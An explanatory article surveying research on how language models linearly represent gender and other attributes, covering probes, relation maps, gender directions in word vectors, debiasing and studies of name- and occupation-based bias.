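# Linear representations of gender and other attributes in language models

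## Hidden states, attributes and three meanings of linear

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next word or fragment of a word. As it processes a name such as "Miles Davis", it computes long lists of numbers, called internal activations, which carry information about the person, including that he was a man, an American and a trumpeter. Researchers who study linear representations test how much of this information they can recover just by multiplying the numbers by fixed weights and adding up the results.

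Gender has been a standard example since 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". This kind of arithmetic works less generally than the famous example suggests. According to Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on an early test but under 30% on a larger one. Interest has grown nonetheless, from 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 to 447 in 2025, by their count.

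### From text to hidden states

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes the four tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Each token starts as a fixed vector, which a stack of layers then revises. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model used in much of this research, has 28 layers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

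In every layer, an attention sublayer adds information from other positions in the text to a token's vector, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time, adds its own output. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state h at the end of the text by a final matrix, the unembedding. This matrix holds one vector u for every token in the vocabulary, and the dot product h · u is that token's score. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. For any two candidate tokens the sum cancels, which leaves

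log [ P("she") / P("he") ] = h · (u_she − u_he)

At the last layer, the model's preference for "she" over "he" is a linear function of the hidden state by construction. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) build their theory on this linear relationship in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Lee and colleagues object when other researchers cite such theory to support claims about earlier layers. The empirical questions are about those earlier layers, where much non-linear computation remains between the hidden state and the answer.

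Within a layer, researchers usually read a subject's representation from the hidden state at its last token. GPT-type models use a mask that lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The hidden state at "Piet" therefore can't include information from "Mennea". Of the name's tokens, only the last one, "nea", can draw on the whole name.

Geva and colleagues tested whether information about a subject gathers at its last token. They took hidden states from the middle of the model, applied the unembedding as if these were final states, and measured what share of the 50 top-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, ignoring common words. At the last subject token, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the other positions they examined. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the top tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J included "football", "NFL"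 and "quarterback". The average of a name's starting vectors scored only 11.5% in the same model, so the layers add most of the information in the resulting representation. Geva and colleagues call this process enrichment and trace it mainly to the early MLP sublayers.

They also blocked attention between chosen positions to see what the prediction depends on. When they stopped the final position from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the predicted answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered that probability when done in earlier layers. On their account, the relation reaches the final position first, and attention there then extracts the requested attribute from the enriched subject. This is why much of the literature uses a single vector, the hidden state at the subject's last token in a chosen layer. This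 vector is called the subject representation and is usually written s.

### Subject, relation, object

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). The relation is the kind of attribute, and the object is its value. A relation template, such as "[s] plays the", turns the triple into a prompt. When the subject replaces [s], the prompt leads the model to produce the object as its next token. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) assembled templates and examples for 47 relations, covering more than 10,000 facts. Most of these facts are encyclopaedic. Seven relations concern social associations, such as the gender or religion that goes with a name. Those seven have only 213 examples between them, including 19 for the relation from names to gender.

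Word order in a template limits what the subject representation can contain. In "Miles Davis plays the", the subject comes first, so the mask guarantees the same representation whatever relation follows. In "The capital of France is", the relation words come before the subject and may affect its representation. Worked examples placed before the prompt can also affect it. Hernandez and colleagues used such examples to estimate their maps, but found that the maps did about as well on subject representations taken from prompts without examples.

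### Three claims under one word

"Gender is linearly represented" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for the others.

One meaning of "linear" is that a linear probe can separate the values of the attribute. A linear probe is a classifier that computes w · s + c from a hidden state s, with weights w and a constant c learned from labelled examples. For gender, it outputs "female" when the result is positive and "male" otherwise. The labels come from outside the model, for instance from a list of names with recorded genders. A researcher checks the claim by counting how many names outside the training set the probe classifies correctly.

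"Linear" can also mean that an affine map takes the subject representation s to the model's own answer. The map multiplies s by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b, giving Ws + b, and researchers generally call this linear too. The result is used in place of the final hidden state, and the unembedding converts it into a token. Hernandez and colleagues compute W from the model's derivatives and define faithfulness as the share of subjects for which this token matches the full model's output.

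A linear map can reproduce a model's answers well even when many of those answers are wrong. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 to tell subjective sentences from factual ones. It did badly, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.63 against the true labels. A linear map fitted to the model's answers reproduced them with a score of 0.88.

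The last meaning concerns intervention. A direction is a vector along which an attribute is said to vary, and the attribute is linear in this sense if moving the representation along that direction changes the model's answer. To test this, researchers add a multiple of the direction to s, run the remaining layers, and check whether the intended new answer ranks first.

Published taxonomies divide the meanings of "linear" slightly differently. Park and colleagues distinguish measurement (a linear probe reads the concept), intervention (an added vector changes it) and subspace (the differences between "queen" and "king", "woman" and "man" and all similar pairs lie along one line). Lee and colleagues add linear separability, because an ordinary probe learns its weights from labels, whereas Park and colleagues derive theirs from word pairs. They also make a more useful distinction between how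 a representation forms and how the model uses it. A probe can help show whether the attribute can be decoded, but only an intervention can help show whether later computation depends on it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses.

### Four names in two dimensions

A small invented example shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers instead of thousands, and the template is "[name] said that". After this layer, the model only computes two scores. The score for "she" is the second number in the hidden state, and the score for "he" is always 1.

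| Name | Recorded gender | Subject representation | Score for "she" | Score for "he" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | female | (2, 3) | 3 | 1 | she |
| Ingrid | female | (3, 0) | 0 | 1 | he |
| John | male | (−2, −2) | −2 | 1 | he |
| Omar | male | (−3, −1) | −1 | 1 | he |

A probe with weights (1, 0) and no constant outputs 2, 3, −2 and −3. The output is positive for both women and negative for both men, so the probe separates them perfectly by gender.

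For the affine map, let W have the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let b be (0, 1). Then Ws + b gives exactly the two scores in the table, so the map matches the model on all four names, including Ingrid, where the model is wrong. Its faithfulness is therefore 100%, while its accuracy against the recorded genders is 75%.

We can try to change the model's answer for John by adding five times the probe's direction, (1, 0), which moves John from (−2, −2) to (3, −2). The probe now outputs 3, which is firmly female. The model's scores are still −2 for "she" and 1 for "he", so it still answers "he", even though gender is perfectly decodable along this direction. Adding (0, 5) instead moves John to (−2, 3) and flips the answer to "she", although the probe still classifies John as male.

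This can easily happen in real models, because a probe picks up anything that correlates with its labels. Park and colleagues note that if French text were mostly about men, a probe for gender could partly learn to detect French. In the example, the first number might track a spelling feature that differs between men's and women's names.

The affine map has the same weakness as the probe. If Ingrid were not in the table, a map that took its "she" score from the first number would match the model on every remaining name, but an edit based on that map would fail as the probe's did. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that a decodable encoding might be "correlative rather than causal", so they test edits separately from faithfulness.

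Extra dimensions make separation easier. A hidden state in Llama-3.1 has 4,096 numbers, and in a space that large a flat boundary can almost always split 19 names into any two groups, even groups chosen at random. Perfect accuracy on the training names is therefore uninformative, and a probe has to be tested on new ones. Even then, a good score is weak evidence of learned structure. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated a network with random, untrained weights and found that a linear readout recovered the two underlying variables almost perfectly once the network had about 100 units. The trained models they studied process images, but the mathematical argument applies to any sufficiently rich set of features. Control tasks, which give the probe arbitrary labels to learn, offer a partial safeguard.

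### The majority baseline

Suppose a model completes a template for 100 occupations and answers "he" 80 times and "she" 20 times. If we set every entry of W to zero and choose a constant b that favours "he", the subject representation no longer affects the output, so the map answers "he" for every occupation. Its faithfulness is 80%, even though it is wrong on all 20 occupations where the model answers "she".

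The majority baseline is the score a map would get by always giving the most common answer, and a result means little unless we know how far it exceeds that baseline. If the baseline is 80%, a score of 80% is no evidence that the map uses the subject at all, and a score of 90% is halfway from the baseline to a perfect score. Averaging the accuracy on "he" cases with the accuracy on "she" cases reveals a map that always gives the same answer, because it gets 100% on one group and 0% on the other, for an average of 50%. Comparing a result with random guessing can make it look better than it is, because guessing evenly between two answers scores 50% even when one answer is much more common.

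In the four-name example, always answering "he" matches the model's output three times out of four. The subjectivity test shows the same thing with real data. Llama-3.1 scored 0.63, and Valer and colleagues report that always choosing the most common label would have scored 0.64. Gemma-2, a smaller model, scored 0.41, and its output probabilities hardly varied from sentence to sentence. It scored 0.91 on their index of such collapse, which runs from 0 to 1. A map with zero weights and a well-chosen constant is almost certain to fit a model like that.

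Relations with few possible answers, such as gender, deserve particular suspicion. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the faithfulness of affine maps from how strongly each subject evokes its answer. For the gender of names, the actual faithfulness was 29 percentage points higher than predicted. They explain that hardly any name is known chiefly for its gender, but the map has only two possible answers.

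### Four views and four disputes

Researchers have proposed four accounts of what a successful linear readout finds:

- Gender is a direction in activation space, so that one vector captures the difference between male and female across many words and contexts, as Park and colleagues hold.
- Each relation has its own affine map from subject to answer, which for many relations closely approximates the model's computation, as Hernandez and colleagues hold.
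- The maps extract coarse properties, such as gender or country, that several relations have in common, as *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes.
- An attribute is linearly decodable to the extent that the subject already evokes it, as Rohweder and colleagues argue, and this fits the finding of Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, that linear structure goes with frequent co-occurrence of subject and object in the training data.

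Four disputes cut across these accounts:

- Rewording a template may or may not change how linear a relation appears.
- When no affine map reproduces the model's answers, the cause may be non-linear storage or a fault in the method.
- A model may carry a decodable attribute that plays no part in its answer.
- Tests on gender and other social attributes use few examples and few possible answers, which leaves it unclear how much they can show.

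## The view that gender is a direction in activation space

In the simplest of the four accounts, one vector, g, represents the difference between male and female. A researcher could then measure how far a word or name leans female by taking the dot product of its activation, h, with g, and could shift that lean by adding a multiple of g to h. The idea comes from word vectors, which predate today's language models and give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence.

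### King, man, woman and queen

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took their word vectors from a neural network that learned to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news. They noticed that pairs of words in the same relation often differ by roughly the same vector. To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", their method computes

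y = x_king − x_man + x_woman

and picks the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with y. Their best vectors answered 39.6% of 8,000 analogy questions correctly, where guessing would get a small fraction of one percent. Those questions all concerned grammatical forms, such as "good" and "better" or "see" and "saw". For gender they drew three word pairs in a figure and gave no separate score.

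The arithmetic "king" − "man" + "woman" also gives "queen" partly because the standard method excludes "king" as an answer. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that the word nearest to the result is very often the word the arithmetic started from.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "man" is (1, 0), "woman" is (1, 1), "king" is (5, 0) and "queen" is (5, 3). Then "king" − "man" + "woman" is (5, 1), which is one unit from "king" and two units from "queen". "Queen" is therefore the nearest word only if the input words are excluded.

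So the method can give the correct answer, "queen", just because it is the closest neighbour of "king", even if the two differences don't match. Bolukbasi and colleagues add that when the nearest word is the starting word, the method usually produces two opposing analogies, "he is to x as she is to y" and "he is to y as she is to x". An analogy that works equally well in reverse provides very little evidence about gender. The rule against returning the starting word also affects the well-known examples of bias, because it prevents the method from answering that man is to doctor as woman is to doctor.

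### A gender direction from ten word pairs

To avoid relying on any single pair, Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten: she and he, her and his, woman and man, Mary and John, herself and himself, daughter and son, mother and father, gal and guy, girl and boy, female and male. Their vectors had 300 numbers per word and came from Google News articles.

The ten differences are not parallel, as they would be in a perfectly regular space, because words have other uses and any finite body of text adds noise. "Man" can also mean humankind, for example, and lawmakers can "grandfather" a regulation. The researchers therefore applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variance in the ten differences, far more than any direction did for ten random vectors, and they took it as g.

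Simpler checks using only the difference between "she" and "he" gave sensible results. The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper and protege. An occupation's position correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped it was, and at 0.81 with its position in a second set of vectors produced by a different algorithm from different text.

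To remove gender from a word that ought to be neutral, they subtracted its component along g and rescaled the result to length 1:

w_new = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

If the gender direction g is (1, 0) and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), subtracting the component along g leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0, 1). A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally far from both. Crowd workers judged 19% of the 150 top-ranked she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the change and 6% afterwards. The score on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0.

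This result supports the single-direction view, because removing one dimension of 300 eliminated most of the stereotyped analogies and left the vectors about as useful as before.

### What remained after the removal

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether two debiasing methods remove gender from word vectors. One was the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. The other, GN-GloVe, pushes gender into one coordinate during training so that users can drop that coordinate later.

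The first test used the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words according to the original vectors, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. The k-means algorithm then sorted these words into two groups by distance alone. The second test used the 5,000 most gendered words, with 1,000 for training a classifier and the other 4,000 for testing it. Both tests had equal numbers of male-leaning and female-leaning words, so always giving the same answer would score 50%.

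| Test | Direction removed: before | Direction removed: after | GN-GloVe: ordinary vectors | GN-GloVe: debiased vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier on unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Removing g changes how far "nurse" is from "she" and "he", but it hardly changes how far it is from other gender-neutral words. "Nurse" is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so anyone who knows which gender those words are associated with can guess the association for "nurse".

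These numbers refute the claim that g holds all the information about gender, but not the weaker claim that g is one direction along which gender varies and a good way to measure it. Gonen and Goldberg accept the weaker claim, writing that the direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it".

At least some of the gender information that remains after removing g is linear. K-means assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between the clusters is always flat. Neither centre has any component along g after the removal, so the 92.5% reflects a linear split along some direction at right angles to g. The classifier's score is less informative because its support vector machine used a radial kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, and a flat boundary might have done as well. The clustering result suggests that gender was spread over several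 directions. For this reason, later methods for erasing an attribute try to remove every linearly readable trace of it.

It is less clear that what remained should count as gender. The most female-leaning words in the Bolukbasi vectors included "petite", "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning included "rookie", "burly" and "hero". Some of the clustering probably follows topics, such as clothing and sport, that correlate with gender in news text. This distinction hardly matters for fairness, because a program that sorts CVs can discriminate through topics just as well, as Gonen and Goldberg point out. It matters more for what g is, since a direction could capture the contrast between "she" and "he" very well and still miss the contrast between cosmetics and football.

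### A formal definition of the direction

Unlike a fixed word vector, a language model's hidden state h can reflect context. A gender direction could exist in the space of hidden states or in the space of unembedding vectors u. Park and colleagues define one in each space and prove how the two are related.

On this view, a concept is something about the next word that can change while everything else stays the same. The concept male⇒female consists of pairs of possible outputs that differ only in gender, such as "man" and "woman", "king" and "queen", or "actor" and "actress". The arrow marks female as the positive end. Two concepts are "causally separable" if each can vary freely regardless of the other's value. Gender and English⇒French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of gender and language.

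This view defines gender more narrowly than everyday usage does, in terms of the words a model might output next. The gender of a person called Maria matters only through its effect on choices between words such as "king" and "queen".

The concept has a direction among the unembeddings if one vector g exists such that u_queen − u_king, u_woman − u_man and every other such difference is a positive multiple of it. Putting this into the formula for the log-odds of two tokens gives

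log [ P("queen") / P("king") ] = h · (u_queen − u_king) = α (h · g)

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. The same g then predicts the odds for every pair, so it works as a probe that nobody had to train on labelled contexts.

For hidden states, Park and colleagues compare contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Suppose that whenever two contexts differ in the odds of a female word and in nothing else, their hidden states differ by a positive multiple of one vector, d. They prove that d · g is then positive, while the dot product of d with the direction of any separable concept is zero. If we add c times d to the hidden state, the log-odds become

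α (h + c d) · g = α (h · g) + α c (d · g)

which rises steadily with c. For English⇒French the added term is zero, so the edit changes gender and leaves the language alone.

The vectors g and d needn't be the same, because training only fixes the dot products between hidden states and unembeddings. If every u is multiplied by an invertible matrix A and every h by the inverse of A's transpose, the model gives exactly the same probabilities, but the angles between its vectors can change. The claim that gender is at right angles to language therefore has no meaning until someone specifies how to measure angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* builds on the similar idea that versions of the hypothesis differ in which representations count as the same.

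Park and colleagues choose a measure that puts separable concepts at right angles. They assume that the language of a word drawn at random from the vocabulary is independent of its gender. From this they derive a family of suitable measures and pick the simplest, which uses the inverse of the unembeddings' covariance matrix. Multiplying the direction g by this inverse gives the direction d: d = Cov(u)⁻¹ g.

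They tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. Male⇒female had only 11 word pairs because each word had to be a single token, which ruled out words such as "princess" (split into "prin" and "cess"). For each concept, they left out one pair at a time, computed the direction from the rest, and checked whether the left-out pair lined up with it. The left-out pairs lined up much better than random word pairs did for every concept except thing⇒part (as in "bus" and "seats").

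They then added multiples of d to the final hidden state of prompts that the model would normally complete with "king". After "Long live the", a small multiple made "Queen" the most likely next word, and three times that amount pushed "king" out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", larger multiples put "woman" first and "queen" second. Adding d raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king".

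The agreement among word pairs is a real finding. The success of the edit is less surprising than it looks. No layers remain after the final hidden state, so once the word pairs agree, the new scores follow almost entirely from the arithmetic above. Park and colleagues say that they don't address the activations of intermediate layers. Their result therefore can't show whether the hidden state at "Maria", halfway through the model, contains a gender direction that later layers use.

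*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also criticizes the geometry, reporting that the right angles Park and colleagues found, and the shapes in a follow-up paper, appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Unrelated vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. In LLaMA-2, the directions for most separable concepts were nearly at right angles to each other even when Park and colleagues measured angles in the ordinary way, but in the smaller Gemma-2B only their own measure gave sensible results.

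### First names on a gender axis

Names are a harder test than "king" and "queen", because most names differ in much more than gender. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) applies the Bolukbasi method to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-mini.

They used the same word pairs but left out Mary and John, so that no first name could influence the axis. For each remaining word, they collected 3,000 Wikipedia sentences and swapped in its counterpart to make 3,000 more for the other word. This gave each word 6,000 sentences, over which they averaged its hidden states. They then applied principal component analysis to the nine pairs to get the axis. They don't name the layer they used, which makes the results hard to compare with those of studies that do.

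Next they placed 470 first names in a fixed set of 240 Wikipedia sentences and averaged each name's hidden states. They labelled a name female if more than half of its bearers in US Social Security records are women. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the label, some from the whole vector of thousands of numbers and others from one number, the name's position on the gender axis. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression on names outside the training set.

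| Model | Whole vector | Position on gender axis | Position on a random axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 55.6% |

In three of the four models, a single number, the position along the gender axis, did at least as well as the whole vector. This is some of the best evidence for the single-direction view, because the axis came from words like "she" and "mother" and was never fitted to names. In Mistral, the axis did about six points worse than the whole vector.

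The accuracies are modest. By An and colleagues' counts, 255 of the 470 names are mostly female, so always answering "female" would score 54%. The names were difficult to classify, since 109 of them are between 10% and 90% female and many are rare. The comparison also somewhat favors the axis. With only about 330 training names, a classifier with thousands of weights will partly fit noise, while a classifier with one input is much less prone to this. With a larger set of names, the classifier that uses the whole vector might well be more accurate.

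Position on the axis also correlated with the percentage of women among people with a given name, and with the model's answer about the person's gender. An and colleagues got this answer by asking the model whether the person was male or female and comparing the scores of the two words. All of these correlations were statistically significant in all four models.

An and colleagues then tested whether an occupation moves a name along the axis. In their prompt, they named a person, gave an occupation such as nurse, asked whether the person was male or female, and began the answer with the name. The occupation can affect the model's representation of the name only where the name appears after it, so they compared the name's position on the axis at its first and second occurrences. They used 28 occupations, with the neutral word "person" as a control.

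Occupations that are mostly female moved names towards the female end, and mostly male ones moved them towards the male end. The probability that the model answered "female" moved the same way. Ambiguous names moved most. In every model except OLMo, strongly male or female names largely kept the gender the model had given them before.

The last experiment tested whether the gender associated with a name affected a task where gender should be irrelevant. The models read short biographies with no gendered pronouns and one of the 470 names filled in, and had to state the person's occupation. This took over 3.5 million prompts per model. Llama-3.1 recognised pastors more often when they had male names and dietitians more often when they had female names. Across names, the correlation between the percentage of people with that name who are women and the rate of correct answers was −0.55 for pastors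 and 0.68 for dietitians. For one dietitian whose biography mentions her pregnancy and "becoming a new mom", Llama-3.1 answered "dietitian" when the name was Bonnie and "personal trainer" when it was Duc.

If the gender axis underlies this bias, a name's position on the axis should better predict the model's answer for occupations where the bias is stronger. Across the 28 occupations, the strength of the bias and the strength of this prediction correlated at 0.61 in Llama-3.1, 0.76 in Mistral, 0.86 in OLMo and 0.90 in Phi-3.5. But in Llama-3.1 and Mistral, the axis-based measure missed some biased occupations, including nurse and journalist, and wrongly flagged others as biased, including physician and accountant. An and colleagues conclude that the measure isn't yet reliable for detecting bias.

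The evidence is also only correlational. Swapping Bonnie for Duc changes the name's apparent gender, but also its rarity, spelling and apparent ethnicity. An and colleagues never edited the hidden state along the axis while keeping the name fixed, so their data can't separate the effect of the axis from the effects of the name's other properties.

### Probes trained on stated gender

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) did run edits of this kind in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*. They studied what chatbots infer about their users, and found the directions from labelled examples instead of word pairs.

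The researchers wrote 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which a user states their gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor). In a typical dialogue, the user says that she is a woman, White and poor, and that her neighbour is rich. Mentioning the neighbour matters because a probe that only detects the word "rich" will misclassify the user's class. Another 500 prompts disclosed none of these attributes, and the researchers translated a quarter of all prompts into ten other languages.

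They trained a linear probe for each attribute at each layer, using the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. That hidden state can draw on everything the user has written. Most work on facts uses the representation of the subject instead.

The table shows each model's best layer and the AUC at that layer, averaged over the three attributes. The AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. The last two columns come from a later test with occupations.

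| Model | Best layer | AUC, stated attributes | Correlation of gender score with share of women | Correlation of class score with hourly wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral 24B | 20 of 40 | 0.995 | 0.785 | 0.430 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 of 40 | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 13 of 24 | 0.990 | 0.823 | 0.701 |
| OLMo2-1B | 13 of 16 | 0.921 | – | – |

Near-perfect scores on stated gender are weak evidence because the prompt contains the answer. Two other checks provide stronger evidence. First, the probes still worked when users only implied their gender. In one example, the user is six months pregnant, and the only person explicitly described as a man is a stranger at a bus stop. Second, for OLMo2, the researchers replaced the linear probe with a small non-linear network and found no significant improvement.

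They then applied the same probes to users who gave only a name or an occupation. The gender probe reached an AUC of 0.989 in Magistral on the 50 most common male and the 50 most common female first names in US census records. The race probe reached 0.984 on last names. These scores aren't directly comparable to the roughly 75% accuracy that An and colleagues report, because common names are much easier to classify than a set full of rare and ambiguous ones, and AUC and accuracy are different measures.

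The probes' gender scores closely followed the share of women in 50 US occupations, as the table shows. The class scores followed wages less closely, especially in Magistral and Qwen3. The pattern seems to come from the training text. OLMo2's training data is public, and in a sample of it, the share of women among people described in an occupation correlated at 0.795 with the gender the probe read from the model. For sports, the correlation was 0.776.

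The occupation result may mean that the model is inferring that a user who works as a nanny is probably a woman. Or the probe may be detecting that "nanny" is a female-leaning word, with no inference about the user. The probe learned from its training dialogues to ignore what users say about their neighbours, but not to ignore stereotyped words in what users say about themselves.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti edited the hidden states by adding multiples of the gender direction at the best layer while the model answered whether the user's first name was more likely Luna or Max. The answers moved steadily from one name to the other as the multiple grew. Similar edits along the race direction changed guesses about whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, and edits along the class direction changed guesses between Manhattan and the South Bronx. Unlike Park and colleagues' edits, these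 passed through further layers before the model answered. They are limited evidence, but the strongest in this group of studies, that later parts of the model depend on the gender direction, at least when the question is about gender.

The link is weaker for everyday advice. The researchers gave models a system prompt that mentioned the user's sport, in the style of a chatbot's memory feature, and asked which of two jobs would suit the user. According to the paper's text, GPT-5 chose the male-stereotyped job in 82.7% of cases with a male-associated sport and 62.5% with a female-associated one. However, the chart's caption describes these figures as stereotypical recommendations split by inferred gender, which could mean that 62.5% of the recommendations for female-associated sports were female-stereotyped jobs. The sport changed the advice on either reading, by about 20 percentage points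 on the first and 45 on the second.

GPT-5 refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", so a test made up only of such requests would have shown no bias. In another experiment, where the only information about the user was a first name, GPT-OSS suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba about twice as often for female names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for male names.

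These experiments changed the prompt, not the activations. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-5's hidden states, so the GPT-5 results can't show that a gender direction influenced the advice. With GPT-OSS, the researchers could have kept the name, removed the gender direction and checked whether the advice changed, but they reported edits only for the guesses about name, origin and neighbourhood. Someone who plays rugby might also get different career advice for reasons unrelated to gender.

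### Whether one symmetric axis is enough

The studies so far treat gender as a line with male at one end, female at the other and neutral in the middle. Several findings do not fit this view well.

A score of zero on a gender axis is evidently not the same as neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the words "male" and "female" both fall on the female side of their axis, with "female" further along. They guess that phrases such as "male nurse" may be responsible. Their procedure would have given the two words identical vectors if it had not included a correction that centred each pair first.

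*Micro-experiment*, an informal online post, found that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, handles male and female nouns differently. The post used attribution graphs, which break a model's activations into components called features and estimate how much each contributes to an output. Gender-related features supplied 73.8% of the measured push towards "woman" after "Mary was a young", but only 28.8% of the push towards "man" after "John was a young". Slightly suppressing the female features changed "woman" to "man", while suppressing the male features much more strongly never produced a female noun. The author suggests that male is the model's default.

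A male default is compatible with the single-axis view. If the model's preference is h · g + b, a negative constant b makes it answer "man" whenever h carries no information about gender. It is harder to explain why John couldn't be turned into a woman, because subtracting enough maleness along a single axis should eventually give femaleness. Still, the experiment used only one small model and two prompts, and the author was unsure whether the percentages were the best measure. Follow-up prompts in German and French also pointed to a male default, but commenters objected that German grammar reveals the gender before the noun appears.

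The alternative to a single gender axis is two directions, one for female and one for male, which can be on or off separately. A single axis shows only the difference between them, so a sentence about a table, which has neither, and a sentence about a married couple, which might have both, would both land near zero. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2025) extends the theory of linear representations to features that have no natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and gives each one its own vector. The same treatment could apply to "female" and "male".

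An and colleagues' data are also compatible with gender having more than one dimension. Their axis explained only 32% to 42% of the variance among the gendered word pairs, though much of the rest may be noise or quirks of particular pairs. In Mistral, two components together seemed to describe the word pairs better than one, but the second component alone predicted the gender of names with 58% accuracy, barely above the 54% for always answering "female".

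### What binary labels leave out

An and colleagues label names as male or female using a 50% cut-off, which discards differences of degree. Dakota, about 30% female, counts as male, and Ivory, about 59% female, counts as female. Uncertainty about both names is reasonable, but it can lower a classifier's accuracy. An and colleagues' comparison with the actual percentages avoids this problem, so it is better evidence for a graded axis than the classification scores are.

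The percentages come from American records, and a name that is mostly male in one country can be mostly female in another. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti use US data on names and wages and a US survey of stereotypes. They also find US patterns in a French and a Chinese model, and suggest this is because the models share English-language training text.

None of these experiments includes people who are neither male nor female, as both groups of researchers acknowledge. This omission matters because a position near the middle of the axis could have at least three explanations: the model has no information about gender, it has conflicting information, or the text describes someone as non-binary. A probe with two labels places all three cases between "male" and "female", so researchers can't distinguish them from its output.

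The log-odds formula has the same limit. The ratio of P("she") to P("he") doesn't depend on the probability of any other word. A model that gives 45% each to "she" and "he" has log-odds of zero, and so does a model that gives 5% to each and 90% to "they", even though the second model strongly favors a pronoun that the male–female axis can't represent.

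## The view that each relation is a linear map from subject to answer

A gender direction can place subjects on a line between two poles, but that doesn't help answer a question like "What is the capital of this country?", which has a different answer for nearly every subject. Hernandez and colleagues therefore look for a matrix for each relation. The matrix for capitals should turn the representation of Norway into a final state that produces "Oslo", and that of England into one that produces "London".

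### Relations as matrices before language models

The idea is much older than current language models. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) represented each concept as a short vector and each relation as a square matrix. They trained both so that multiplying the matrix by the subject's vector gives a vector close to that of the right answer.

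The simplest test was arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9, wrapping round after 9. Two dimensions are enough, because the ten digits can sit 36 degrees apart on a circle, where "+3" is a rotation by 108 degrees. This rotation takes 4, at 144 degrees, to 252 degrees, the position of 7. Training on 70 of the 90 possible facts produced an equivalent arrangement, and the trained model answered all 90 correctly.

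Paccanaro and Hinton maximised the probability of the right answer relative to all the other concepts, with a concept's probability falling as its distance from the product grows. Simply minimising the distance between the product and the right answer doesn't work as a training goal, because shrinking every vector to zero makes all the distances zero.

They also used two family trees with 24 people, 12 relations such as "aunt", and 112 facts. Using three numbers to represent each person, the method correctly completed 12 facts left out of training. When the facts about one boy's two aunts were both left out, it still produced both correct answers. Earlier neural networks typically made one or two errors with only four facts left out.

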